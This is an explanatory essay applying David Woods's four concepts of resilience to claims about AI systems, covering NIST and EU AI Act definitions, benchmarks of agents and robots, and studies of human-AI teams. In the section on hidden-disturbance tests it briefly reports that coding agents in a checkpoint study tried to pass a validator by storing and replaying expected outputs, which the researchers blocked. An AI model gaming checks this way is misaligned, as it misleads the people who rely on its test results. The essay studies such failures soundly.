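# David Woods's Four Concepts of Resilience and Claims about Resilient AI

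## What Woods means by the four concepts of resilience

In ordinary English, resilience is the ability to withstand trouble or recover from it. Engineers, ecologists, psychologists and disaster planners all use the word, but not always in the same sense. In 2015 David Woods, an American safety researcher at Ohio State University, sorted their uses into four concepts: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because people now speak of resilient AI systems, resilient teams of people and machines, and societies resilient to AI, and they can mean any of the four.

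Woods trained as a psychologist, worked on control rooms for power plants, and advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. He helped found resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the early 2000s, partly in response to a series of NASA accidents. Researchers in the field study how organisations such as hospitals, mission control centres and internet companies cope with events nobody planned for, and how they build or lose that ability.

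By 2015, the term "resilience" was widely used but had no agreed meaning. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, called the label "hyper-popular" and noted that proposed definitions were multiplying too. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, mention one review that compared 251 definitions.

### The four definitions

Rebound is a return to normal or earlier functioning after a disruption. To assess a claim of rebound, one needs to know how far and how fast the system recovers. This requires a record of performance over time that shows the level before the event, how far performance fell and how long it took to recover. Engineers call the plot of this record a performance curve, and it is usually shaped like a bathtub seen from the side. Mentges and colleagues give full restoration within three days of an earthquake as an example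 of such a measure. They also note that "recovery" is ambiguous, since most authors accept a return to any normal state of operation, while a few require a return to the state before the event.

Robustness is the ability to continue working under disturbances that the designers foresaw and modelled. Woods includes it because many writers treat it as a synonym for resilience. In *Resilience is a Verb*, the slides for a talk, he ties it to "well-modeled disruptions", which means somebody must already have written down the disturbance, its size and its likely effects. The evidence for robustness is therefore a list of the disturbances the system withstands, and up to what size, with a test or an analysis for each. For instance, a power company might show that 80% of households would keep their supply through an earthquake of a given strength.

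Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when a surprise challenges its boundaries. Woods had called this "resilience" since 2006, but he coined a new term because the old word had too many other uses. His guiding question in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) is "What do systems draw on to stretch to handle surprises?" He asks for evidence from contrasting cases. In some, people built up this ability to make up for a system's growing brittleness. In others, the ability declined or somebody undermined it, and a failure followed. Many of the cases come from hospital emergency departments, because their staff constantly adjust to changing patient loads and have to work in a completely different way after a mass casualty event.

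Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over repeated cycles of change, including by changing how the system adapts. Woods locates it in "network architectures", the lasting arrangement of a system's units and the ties between them. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* describes it as second-order change, because adapting is already a change and here the system changes its way of adapting. One well-handled emergency cannot show that a system has this ability. The evidence has to cover several cycles, and it should include systems that adapted well at first and collapsed when some other feature of their environment changed.

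Only the question for graceful extensibility is in Woods's own words. The other three follow from his definitions.

### Why rebound and robustness are not enough

Although Woods does not deny that recovery and robustness are worth having, he objects to the rebound concept because adaptive capacities exist before the disruptions that require them. He makes this argument in *Resilience is a Verb*, a 2018 chapter that shares its title with the slides. A recovery curve therefore omits the cause of the recovery. Suppose two hospitals both return to normal in six hours, one because it keeps a trained reserve and the other because three nurses happened to stay past the end of their shift. Their recovery curves are identical, but the first hospital is more likely to recover as well next time.

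Woods's deeper objection to robustness is that enlarging the range of events a system can handle can make matters worse beyond that range. Carlson and Doyle describe how this happens in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They study systems that design or natural selection has optimised for high output in the presence of some hazard. Such systems are efficient and robust to the uncertainties their design allowed for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. For example, a forester who wants as much timber as possible might clear firebreaks only where lightning usually strikes and leave the trees dense everywhere else. Ordinary fires stay small, but a spark in the wrong place burns most of the forest. The sizes of such losses follow a power law, a distribution in which small events are common and enormous ones are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve.

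Woods quotes a 2000 letter by the same two researchers, which calls such systems "fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". He concludes that as organisations grow and pursue optimality, their average performance improves, but the proportion of large collapses also rises. Falling incident counts therefore don't reassure him, because they would also fall in a system that was becoming more brittle. In the slides, he says systems can be "reliable and brittle". He supports this with theory and cases, including the computer failures that stopped online financial trading in June 2018, but doesn't measure how steep the trade-off is in a given organisation.

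Optimised systems are brittle, but Woods argues that people keep them from failing more often. Staff see trouble coming, improvise, and fill gaps in the design so smoothly that managers at a distance hardly notice the difficulty. Managers can then unknowingly cut the slack that staff were relying on.

### How graceful extensibility works

In 2018 Woods developed these ideas into a theory that assumes resources are always finite and change continues. Because resources are finite, every system has a limited range of responses. The boundary is the zone where that range stops being enough. It can be crisp or blurred, and it moves. According to Woods, people with a stake in a system easily become overconfident about where its boundary lies.

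A surprise is an event that the system's model of the world does not cover, whether the event is rare or common. A once-a-century earthquake is not a surprise in this sense to a hospital with a sound earthquake plan, but a software fault that nobody understands is a surprise even if it recurs every week.

A system's capacity for manoeuvre is the range of responses it still has available for coming demands. Current work uses up this capacity, and saturation is the point at which none remains. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what ongoing and upcoming demands will need. He then defines brittleness in two ways. Descriptively, it is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundary. Operationally, it is too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. The operational definition is more useful because it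 can, in principle, apply to a system that has not yet collapsed.

When a system with enough graceful extensibility nears the boundary, somebody notices that the margin is shrinking. The system then calls on new resources, responses, relationships or priorities while it still has room to do so, and it keeps meeting its most important goals in what Woods calls a new regime of performance. It needs to start early because a saturated team has nobody free to organise the help. Woods considers graceful extensibility necessary for long-run survival. He told control engineers that "viability requires extensibility" in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a lecture in which he also applied the argument to AI.

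Graceful extensibility is easily confused with graceful degradation, which means losing performance gradually instead of all at once. A machine that switches to a safe mode in an emergency degrades gracefully. Woods combined that phrase with "software extensibility", the practice of designing a program so that programmers can add to it later without rebuilding it. Unlike graceful degradation, which manages a loss, graceful extensibility involves bringing in something the system was not using before.

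Woods set the theory out as ten "proto-theorems". A "unit" in them is anything that adapts, from one person to a whole organisation. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, reproduce them, and in brief they run as follows:

1. Every unit has a finite capacity to adapt, and so a limited range of responses.
2. Events will fall outside that range, and a unit with no answer to them is brittle.
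3. Every unit risks saturation, so each needs some way to extend its range.
4. No unit can manage this risk alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can widen or narrow one another's capacity for manoeuvre.
6. Units put pressure on each other as they pursue their goals, and each shifts its trade-offs in response.
7. Units perform differently near saturation, so they need both a base capacity and an extended one, and each limits the other.
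8. Every unit is local, and no place in the network is the best one.
9. Any single viewpoint hides something, and units overcome this by comparing several.
10. Units always misjudge their own and others' capacity to some degree, so correcting the error takes continuing effort.

The "proto" is apt because these are general claims in ordinary prose, without mathematical proofs. In the second, finite capacity and continuing change do not entail that a change will exceed a particular system's capacity within its lifetime, since the changes might all be small. The claim that changes regularly exceed capacity is plausible but empirical, and Woods himself suggested that the theory needed testing.

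Moerman and colleagues made a first attempt using the case of the V250, a high-speed train for the route between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The trains broke down repeatedly, one lost a base plate because of ice, and the whole fleet came out of service on 17 January 2013. The researchers divided the ten statements into 24 sub-patterns, searched reports, memos and videos for each, and found 21 of them.

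That is weaker support than it sounds. One researcher did all the coding, the team picked the case because it was a failure, and some of the sub-patterns, such as conflict between the goals of different parties, would turn up in almost any troubled project. The team also counted as a match one finding that, by their own note, reflects traditional risk management and not the risk of saturation. They found no recognition of capacity for manoeuvre, no treatment of risk as a function of how much of that capacity remained, and no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity. These three misses could be due to the project rather than the theory, but they deserve more attention because they involve the parts that would let somebody quantify graceful extensibility. Moerman and colleagues concede that capacity for manoeuvre "currently lacks measurability".

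### An invented example

In a made-up example, a response team can handle 10 units of demand an hour. Routine work takes 7 units, so the team's capacity for manoeuvre is 3. An event then adds 5 units an hour for three hours. Demand rises to 12 units, which is 2 more than the team can handle, so unfinished work builds up.

A manager who promises rebound promises normal service within a set time, say three hours after the event ends. During the event, the team falls behind by 2 units an hour and finishes with a backlog of 6. Its 3 spare units an hour then clear the backlog in two hours, which keeps her promise. If routine work takes 9 units an hour instead of 7, the same event leaves a backlog of 12, and the team needs twelve hours to recover because it has only 1 unit an hour to spare. The event and the team's skill are the same in both cases, but the team had less margin beforehand in the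 second.

A manager who promises robustness has anticipated this surge, perhaps because one follows every big storm, and has raised capacity to 12. The team can handle the surge, but doing so uses all of its capacity. A drill can confirm this in an afternoon. The promise covers only storm surges of up to 5 units.

Now suppose that the extra calls come from a fault nobody has seen before, so no plan fits, and nobody can tell whether they will stop at 5 units. Graceful extensibility means that the team would notice its margin shrinking and get help from another team before saturation, perhaps at 9 units, when it has 1 left. The other team lends 2 units, which again brings capacity to 12. Lending them sets back its own work somewhat, and it expects similar help later.

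The robust team and the extensible team end up with the same capacity, but they differ in whether anyone had modelled the event. If the two teams had agreed beforehand to lend 2 units in every storm surge, the loan would be part of the plan and would count as robustness. A team with 15 units of its own would not be more extensible. Its boundary would be further out, but that would not settle what happens there. If the original team had handled its 12 units of demand by dropping the 2 least urgent and doing the other 10 properly, that would be graceful degradation, which is much better than chaos but adds no capacity.

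Sustained adaptability means that people will still have a working arrangement for help after the organisation changes, even if they have had to replace the original one. For example, the organisation might merge the two teams next year and hand half their work to a contractor the year after. A drill this week could not confirm that an arrangement for help would still work after those changes.

### An objection from infrastructure research

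Mentges and colleagues classify graceful extensibility as "one aspect of the adaptive capacity", the aspect concerned with challenges that change and grow, rather than as a separate category. Their glossary, written for critical infrastructures such as power grids, divides resilience into three capacities. Absorptive capacity keeps the initial impact of an event small, restorative capacity brings performance back, and adaptive capacity is the ability to learn from disruptions and change the system before the next one.

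Surprise matters to them, since their own definition of resilience covers unspecific and possibly unforeseen events. But they chose the three capacities to make resilience measurable, so that an improvement in each would have a distinct effect on performance curves and an operator who had paid for an improvement could check whether it worked. This is a serious reason, given the trouble that Moerman and colleagues had with capacity for manoeuvre.

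This classification does not quite fit, however. In the glossary, adaptive capacity operates mainly between disruptions, while temporary measures during a disruption are called "resourcefulness" and fall under absorptive capacity. Graceful extensibility belongs to both, since people prepare it between disruptions and use it during them. Mentges and colleagues also use "robustness" differently from Woods. They place it among the capacities that help against any disruption and use "protection" for hardening a system against identified threats, which is closer to what Woods means by robustness.

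The disagreement affects what evidence an assessor will accept. Mentges and colleagues agree with Woods that nobody can determine resilience from a single curve, but they expect curves from several disruptions to reveal the capacities behind them. For Woods, curves describe past events, so an assessor must also find out how much margin the system has now and where help would come from in an event unlike the earlier ones. The robust team in the example could absorb five storms and produce five excellent curves, and the assessor would still know no more about how it would handle the unexplained fault. For judging claims of resilience, that is reason enough to keep graceful extensibility separate, even though the assessor must then rely on case studies and judgement instead of the graphs that Mentges and colleagues can plot.

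## How to check a claim that an AI system is resilient

A company that calls its AI product resilient might mean that the product tolerates typing errors, restarts after a crash, or copes with situations nobody planned for. A test that supports one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. The following five steps use Woods's distinctions to check such claims, but the steps themselves are not from Woods.

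1. Say what counts as the system. It may be a language model alone or an AI agent, which is a model together with the tools and software that let it act over many steps. An agent can recover from a model's mistake by, for example, rerunning a failed program. It can also fail while the model is working perfectly, because a tool has broken.
2. List the disturbances and mark those the designers foresaw. Anything in the developer's own test set is foreseen, however nasty it is.
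3. Name the concept. If the claim covers several, split it up and check each part.
4. State what evidence would support the claim, before looking at the results. The right kind depends on the concept: a recovery curve suits a claim of rebound but not one of sustained adaptability.
5. Ask what the gain cost elsewhere. The price may be time, money, performance on ordinary tasks or another team's spare capacity.

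The fourth step is harder than it looks because Woods regards resilience as a set of capabilities for future action, not a state. An assessor has to infer from past results how the system will handle a disruption that has not happened yet, and this inference is weaker the less that disruption resembles earlier ones.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls AI systems resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events", or if they can keep their functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A paragraph later, it defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event".

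NIST does not use Woods's categories, so matching its definitions to them requires interpretation. The later definition clearly describes rebound. The earlier one combines graceful degradation with something close to robustness, although Woods limits robustness to disturbances that somebody has modelled and NIST includes unexpected ones. Keeping functions and structure through change is close to sustained adaptability, except that a system may have to change its structure to keep adapting. Neither definition mentions extending the system's capacity. A chatbot that fails under an attack and works normally again the next morning meets the later definition but not the earlier one, because it neither withstood the attack nor degraded gracefully.

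Definitions of resilient AI often combine several meanings of resilience. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) merges several NIST glossary entries into one definition that covers preparing for, withstanding, adapting to and recovering from "known or unknown changes". An assessor would have to split that definition into at least three claims before testing them.

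The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour through attacks such as tampering with training data.

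Most of this is robustness, because the article lists types of disturbance in advance. A backup can also help a system rebound, and a fail-safe plan is a form of graceful degradation. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This restricts a harmful kind of adaptation but does not require a system to stay able to adapt. The "technical and organisational measures" the article calls for could support graceful extensibility, for instance through staff who can step in when something unforeseen happens, but the article does not require this.

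The phrase "as resilient as possible" sets no testable level, and technical standards are supposed to supply one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a system that complies with the EU's harmonised standards counts as meeting the Act's requirements, so the standards will largely determine what evidence providers produce. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, only one of those standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

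### Rebound in scientific programs

Large scientific simulations run for hours or days on many processors, and a single failure can abort the whole job. Programmers guard against this with checkpoint and restart, in which the program regularly saves its state and resumes from the latest save after a crash. Writing checkpoint code takes expertise because the programmer must work out exactly which data the program needs to continue.

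Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications*, tested whether coding agents could write checkpoint code. They removed the existing checkpoint code from 16 programs and had agents running on three different models write it from scratch, for a total of 48 combinations of program and model. An automatic validator then killed one process partway through a run, restarted the program, and checked that the final output was correct and that the restart had saved a worthwhile amount of time. An agent whose code failed could revise it, up to a limit of ten rounds.

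The agents produced working code in 41 of the 48 settings. Six of the seven failures involved programs that scatter their essential data across several modules. The working code usually slowed normal runs by less than 3%, and a crash typically added a few seconds, about the same as with the human-written code. This is good evidence of rebound, because the researchers measured both the recovery and the time it took. But the evidence is narrow, because a setting counted as a failure only if all three attempts failed, the test runs lasted between one and about three minutes on a single machine, and the only fault was a process that stopped. A processor that kept running but produced wrong numbers would need another test.

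An attempt cost between $54 and $116 on average, depending on the model. For one astrophysics program, an agent's code saved checkpoints about 53 times the size of the human version's.

The first of the five steps matters most here because the scientific programs gained the resilience, not the agents. Nobody crashed an agent halfway through its work to see whether it could resume. A company could truthfully advertise that its agents make other software resilient, but the 41 successes would not support a claim that the agents themselves are resilient.

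### Robustness to typos and repeated questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests of language models without changing their meaning. It added typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks or a persona, or paraphrased the question. Average accuracy fell by as much as about 21%, with the largest falls among small models. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change also lowered the accuracy of two leading commercial models from 2025, by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). A single type of change altered the ranking of six freely downloadable models in 63% of cases.

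The researchers also asked how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Their brittleness score is a simple fraction:

brittleness score = variance due to wording ÷ (variance due to wording + variance due to difficulty)

A score of zero means that a model gets the same questions right regardless of wording. Most of the downloadable models scored about one half, and the commercial ones scored more than a quarter. These scores are upper limits, because each question ran only once per wording and some answers would have changed even with the same wording.

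Romanou and colleagues use "brittleness" differently from Woods. He means a sudden collapse past a boundary, whereas most of the losses they found are a few points of accuracy under expected disturbances. In his terms, they measured a shortage of robustness. Their list of alterations shows a buyer what the result covers, but the result may not hold for combinations of them. Applying two alterations together reduced one small model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test by up to about 45%.

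A good average can hide inconsistency even when the wording isn't altered. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. That drop matters to anyone who needs the right answer every time, though arithmetic explains some of it. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

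Only the variants in this result test robustness. Asking the same question again introduces no disturbance, so it tests what NIST calls reliability, which is consistent performance under unchanged conditions. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam around questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Because they tested models without external tools, the 86% may not apply to an agent that checks its work or to one whose small errors accumulate.

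### Robots in a simulated house

The closest attempt to measure Woods's concepts in AI agents is *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), by researchers in China and Singapore. An embodied agent is an AI agent that acts through a body, in this case a simulated robot. The researchers compared ten methods of controlling these agents on 400 household tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room. They disturbed the surroundings, objects and instructions with varying severity.

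Their measure of rebound is recovery cost. The count starts when a robot departs from the normal course of a task and stops when it is back on an acceptable one. In simplified form:

recovery cost = sum over the steps in between of (time taken ÷ normal time × excess effort) ÷ normal work remaining

Excess effort combines extra planning, extra movement and retries, and lost progress or added risk, all compared with undisturbed runs at the same stage. For robustness, the researchers measured how erratic a robot's behaviour becomes when the conditions change slightly:

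instability = the largest value of (change in erratic behaviour ÷ size of the disturbance)

The third measure, stress capacity, is meant to capture graceful extensibility. The researchers set minimum standards for progress, completion of subgoals, recovery cost, stability and safety. At each level of severity they express performance on each standard as a ratio, where 1 means that the robot just meets it. They average the lowest few ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin:

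stress capacity = the highest severity, from 0 to 1, at which the margin is still zero or more

Results for six of the ten methods show why a success rate alone is not enough.

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
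| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| Baseline | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is almost five times as high. For a household robot, that could mean many more wasted trips. A low recovery cost is not enough by itself either, because a robot that gave up at the first difficulty might do very little recovery work. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but completes only 38.5% of its tasks.

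Stress capacity is harder to interpret. CycleVLA fails almost four tasks in five and still scores higher than Reflexion. Averaging may partly explain this, because a good ratio can offset a bad one. If the two lowest ratios were 0.8 for recovery cost and 1.3 for safety, their average would be 1.05, and the robot would have a positive margin even though it broke the limit on recovery cost. The choice of minimum standards could also matter.

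The researchers then modified a robot's planner to improve each quality in turn. For graceful extensibility, they added a monitor that detects when the robot is stuck, such as when it keeps waiting, and signals the planner either to do something useful or to stop. Completion rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.70 to 99.59. A change aimed at stability lowered completion from 0.903 to 0.750. The researchers give no margins of error for these comparisons, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, they report the tradeoffs of each improvement, as the fifth step requires, and a single resilience score would not show them.

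### Whether the study measures graceful extensibility

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* cites Woods's four concepts but gives one of them, graceful extensibility, a different meaning. In the study, it ensures that under excessive stress "performance declines gracefully and predictably rather than collapsing catastrophically", which is graceful degradation. The stress capacity formula doesn't measure whether a robot brought in anything new, so a robot with a strong motor and a large battery could score well without finding a new way to do a task.

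The testers also chose the stresses and graded them from mild to severe, so a high score mostly supports a claim of robustness up to a stated severity. The monitor for stuck robots is a similar case, because the researchers built it to respond to a particular failure they had seen. That is sensible engineering, but the designers have foreseen that failure if it happens again.

The other two measures might even count against a robot that did extend its capacity. Frequent replanning raises the instability score, and extra planning and movement raise the recovery cost. A robot that responded to a surprise by abandoning its plan and fetching a tool from another room would do all of these things. The study does not measure sustained adaptability, on the grounds that it is harder to observe while a robot carries out a task. That is reasonable, provided nobody uses the other three scores as evidence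 of sustained adaptability.

Every test must specify its disturbances, but only the testers need to know them in advance. The researchers' best defense is that without a record of what happened to the robots, nobody could repeat the test or compare two methods fairly. Surprise, however, depends on what the system's model of the world covers, so a fully specified disturbance can still surprise the system if the testers keep it from the designers.

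### A test with hidden disturbances

None of these studies ran such a test, but one is not hard to outline. The designers hand over a finished system, and independent testers pick types of disturbance that the designers have not seen, rather than stronger versions of familiar ones. Suppose a robot is laying a table with light and heavy dishes when its grip loses half its strength, and the kitchen has a trolley that its instructions do not mention. The robot degrades gracefully if it carries the light dishes and leaves the heavy ones, but it extends its capacity if it notices the problem early, fetches the trolley and finishes the job.

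The testers would repeat the trial without the trolley. If the robot did equally well, it probably had strength to spare, and its success would not be evidence of extension. They would credit the robot for finding a new resource or method and for acting before it was overwhelmed. They would separately report the extra time it spent fetching the trolley, so that the delay did not cancel out the credit for using it.

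However, a test that gives credit for new methods needs rules about which ones count. In the checkpoint study, agents sometimes tried to pass by storing the expected output and replaying it after the crash. Nguyen and colleagues blocked this by randomising the inputs and isolating the agents from earlier results. They also saw a more legitimate change of approach on one difficult program, where an agent that kept failing to pick out the essential data saved everything it could reach instead. This worked, although the researchers consider it inefficient and unreliable. A hidden-disturbance test should reward the second kind of improvisation but not the first, and the testers would sometimes have to judge which kind they were seeing.

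Testers could use each type of disturbance only once or twice, because after they publish it, designers can prepare for it and it becomes a test of robustness. Even a disturbance that is new to the designers may be familiar to a language model whose training data describes thousands of similar mishaps. Testers could reduce this problem by inventing changes specific to the simulated house, but they could not rule it out. To test sustained adaptability, they would have to introduce new disturbances after each major change to the system or its surroundings and check whether the system still found ways to cope.

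## How to check resilience when people and AI agents work together

Most AI agents work with people, who set their tasks, check their output and step in when something goes wrong. Even if an agent passes every test on its own, its team can still fail. Woods therefore assesses the team, and he took this view long before language models existed.

### Woods's argument about AI

In the early 1980s, Woods and his colleagues tested the AI programs of the day as their handbooks recommended. He recalled on the podcast Profound that ordinary combinations of circumstances soon went beyond the knowledge built into the programs, so the team did not have to invent difficult cases. In his lecture to the 2021 American Control Conference, Woods said he had warned since 1987 that brittleness hampers autonomous systems in risky work. He complained that people usually answered that the next advance would fix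 it.

Autonomous systems fail less often than their brittleness would suggest because people handle what the systems can't, as they do in Woods's account of optimised systems. In the lecture, he called these people the "ad hoc source" of graceful extensibility because nobody planned for them to supply it.

He also borrows the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model fits the world it is in, so it does what would be right if the model were accurate. Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the point in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), which is about automated systems with a lot of autonomy and authority. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), Woods added that people delegate more authority to more capable machines, so the consequences are greater when those machines misbehave.

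In that talk, Woods called the 20 October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, a "benchmark failure" because a breakdown in one layer cut off many apparently unrelated services. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among them. The software at fault was ordinary automation, not AI agents, but it was literal-minded in Wiener's sense.

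According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption began in the address records that other programs use to find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of a second program carry the plans out. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another copy had installed an even newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which erased every address for the service. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

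### Three ways a team breaks down

Woods describes three ways adaptive systems break down. He does not say which of them occurred in the AWS outage, but two are easy to find in the company's account. He also did not propose the warning signs suggested here for teams with AI agents.

Decompensation happens when trouble builds up faster than a system can respond. After engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses, another AWS system had to re-register servers before customers could start new machines on them. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. The system stayed busy but made no progress for nearly two hours, until engineers held back incoming work and restarted parts of the system. In a team with AI agents, the sign to look for is a growing queue of agent requests waiting for a person's decision. A short queue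 doesn't show that the team is keeping up if people are approving requests too fast to have read them. Woods says skill at anticipation offsets the risk of decompensation.

Groups work at cross-purposes when each pursues its own goal in a way that makes the others' work harder. Later in the outage, AWS's automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed the checks, dropped out of service, and returned when it passed the next check. The extra load slowed the checking system and triggered an automatic failover (a switch away from equipment that seems to have failed), which removed still more working capacity. In a mixed team, the signs are that agents keep reversing one another's changes, or that every agent meets its target while the shared result gets worse. The remedy is skill at synchronising work across roles and levels.

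A system can also get stuck in outdated approaches. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Before the accident, NASA, under schedule pressure, discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its boundaries. A stuck agent might retry a failed repair with small variations, or follow an instruction after the reason for it no longer applies. People are also stuck when they treat each odd result as a one-off. For this problem Woods recommends proactive learning, which means that people and agents revise their picture of the world before a failure forces them to.

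### Evidence from cockpits and hospital wards

Aircraft crews have worked with several interacting machines for decades. In his 2025 talk, Woods summarised *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), in which Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the automation and the actual situation, and how they were resolved.

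They found that one automated system could hide the misbehaviour of another. A system that compensated for a fault elsewhere could also carry the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew found it harder to recover. For instance, an autopilot might hold a plane level against a growing imbalance until it could no longer compensate, then hand the crew a plane that was about to roll. Some automated systems overruled the crew's attempts to fix the problem. Hidden connections could also cause supposedly independent backups to fail together.

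Crews played a central part in resolving these situations by changing which automated systems did what. This was hard because crews could not always tell which person or machine had authority over a function, and control sometimes came back to them late and all at once.

This partly supports Woods's view that people supply the adaptation. In his summary, Woods doesn't say how many of the eighteen cases showed each problem, so an assessor can learn from it which problems to look for but not how often to expect them. A set of incidents also can't show whether automation made flying safer overall.

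The same talk mentions, without naming it, a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people depending on how hard the problem was. This is probably the nursing experiment that its researchers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to need emergency attention and low ratings to the rest. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both.

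Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If the score reflects how far apart participants rated the two groups of patients, a loss of 100% means they could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger loss means they rated the groups in the wrong order.

The average could easily hide this. Using the midpoint of each range, a hospital would see an average gain as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were this misleading and the rest were as helpful as the best ones. Patients in the misleading cases would still be worse off than without the tool.

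Explanations did not solve the problem. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanations.

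The nursing result suggests that having a human reviewer does not guarantee resilience. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, so the nurses should have been able to correct it. But when the algorithm was wrong on those cases, the nurses made mistakes too, and they did not reliably recognise which predictions to distrust. People can fill the gaps in a design only if they notice them, and here the algorithm's advice made that harder. The participants were mostly students reading old cases, so experienced staff at a bedside might do better. A company that relies on human review should show that its reviewers catch the errors.

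### Groups of people and groups of language models

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents running on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Each group played a game in which players harvest apples from six trees. Apples grow back according to how many remain on the tree, but a tree dies if somebody takes its last apple. The researchers added a bot that never stopped harvesting. They also removed apples at random one to three times per game, with each apple at risk having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing. That made nine scenarios, which every group played in order of difficulty, some with communication and some without.

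They scored each group on four indicators: apples left, trees left, how equally players shared the harvest, and how long players waited between apples. In simplified form:

score for one indicator = average over the game of (value with disruption ÷ normal value), counting the time before the disruption as 1

The printed formula weights each period after the disruption by its length twice. An unaffected group would then not score 1, so the researchers presumably meant an average like this one. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest score.

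Human groups scored higher than the agents across the range of disruptions. Talking helped people only slightly, because they already coordinated well. It helped the agents more, but their scores still fell sharply when apple removals were both frequent and severe. The agents tended to take the last apples, whereas people left them. The agents seem to have kept an outdated approach too long, since they carried memories from one scenario to the next and could have learned from them.

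The researchers then ran a game that was four times as long and had slower regrowth. Only people played it, because the agents had usually destroyed the orchard within the length of the original game. Human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios and kept about 60% of their trees.

As with the household robots, the researchers chose and graded the shocks, so they mostly measured robustness and rebound. They also didn't test teams that combined people and agents. GPT-4 was already old when they published, so the result should not be used to judge current agents. The study is still useful as a warning that frequent messages are poor evidence that a team is coordinating, since both people and agents mostly shared observations and made few proposals or agreements.

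### Five checks for a mixed team

In the 2025 talk, Woods lists five directions for research and design that could help people and software agents coordinate. The checks below turn them into questions for an assessor, which Woods does not do himself.

1. Ask for a study of past incidents that traces what each agent did, what information it was acting on and what people knew at the time. It should cover incidents the team handled well, since these show who noticed the trouble and what they drew on. A report that stops at "operator error" or "model error" does not pass.
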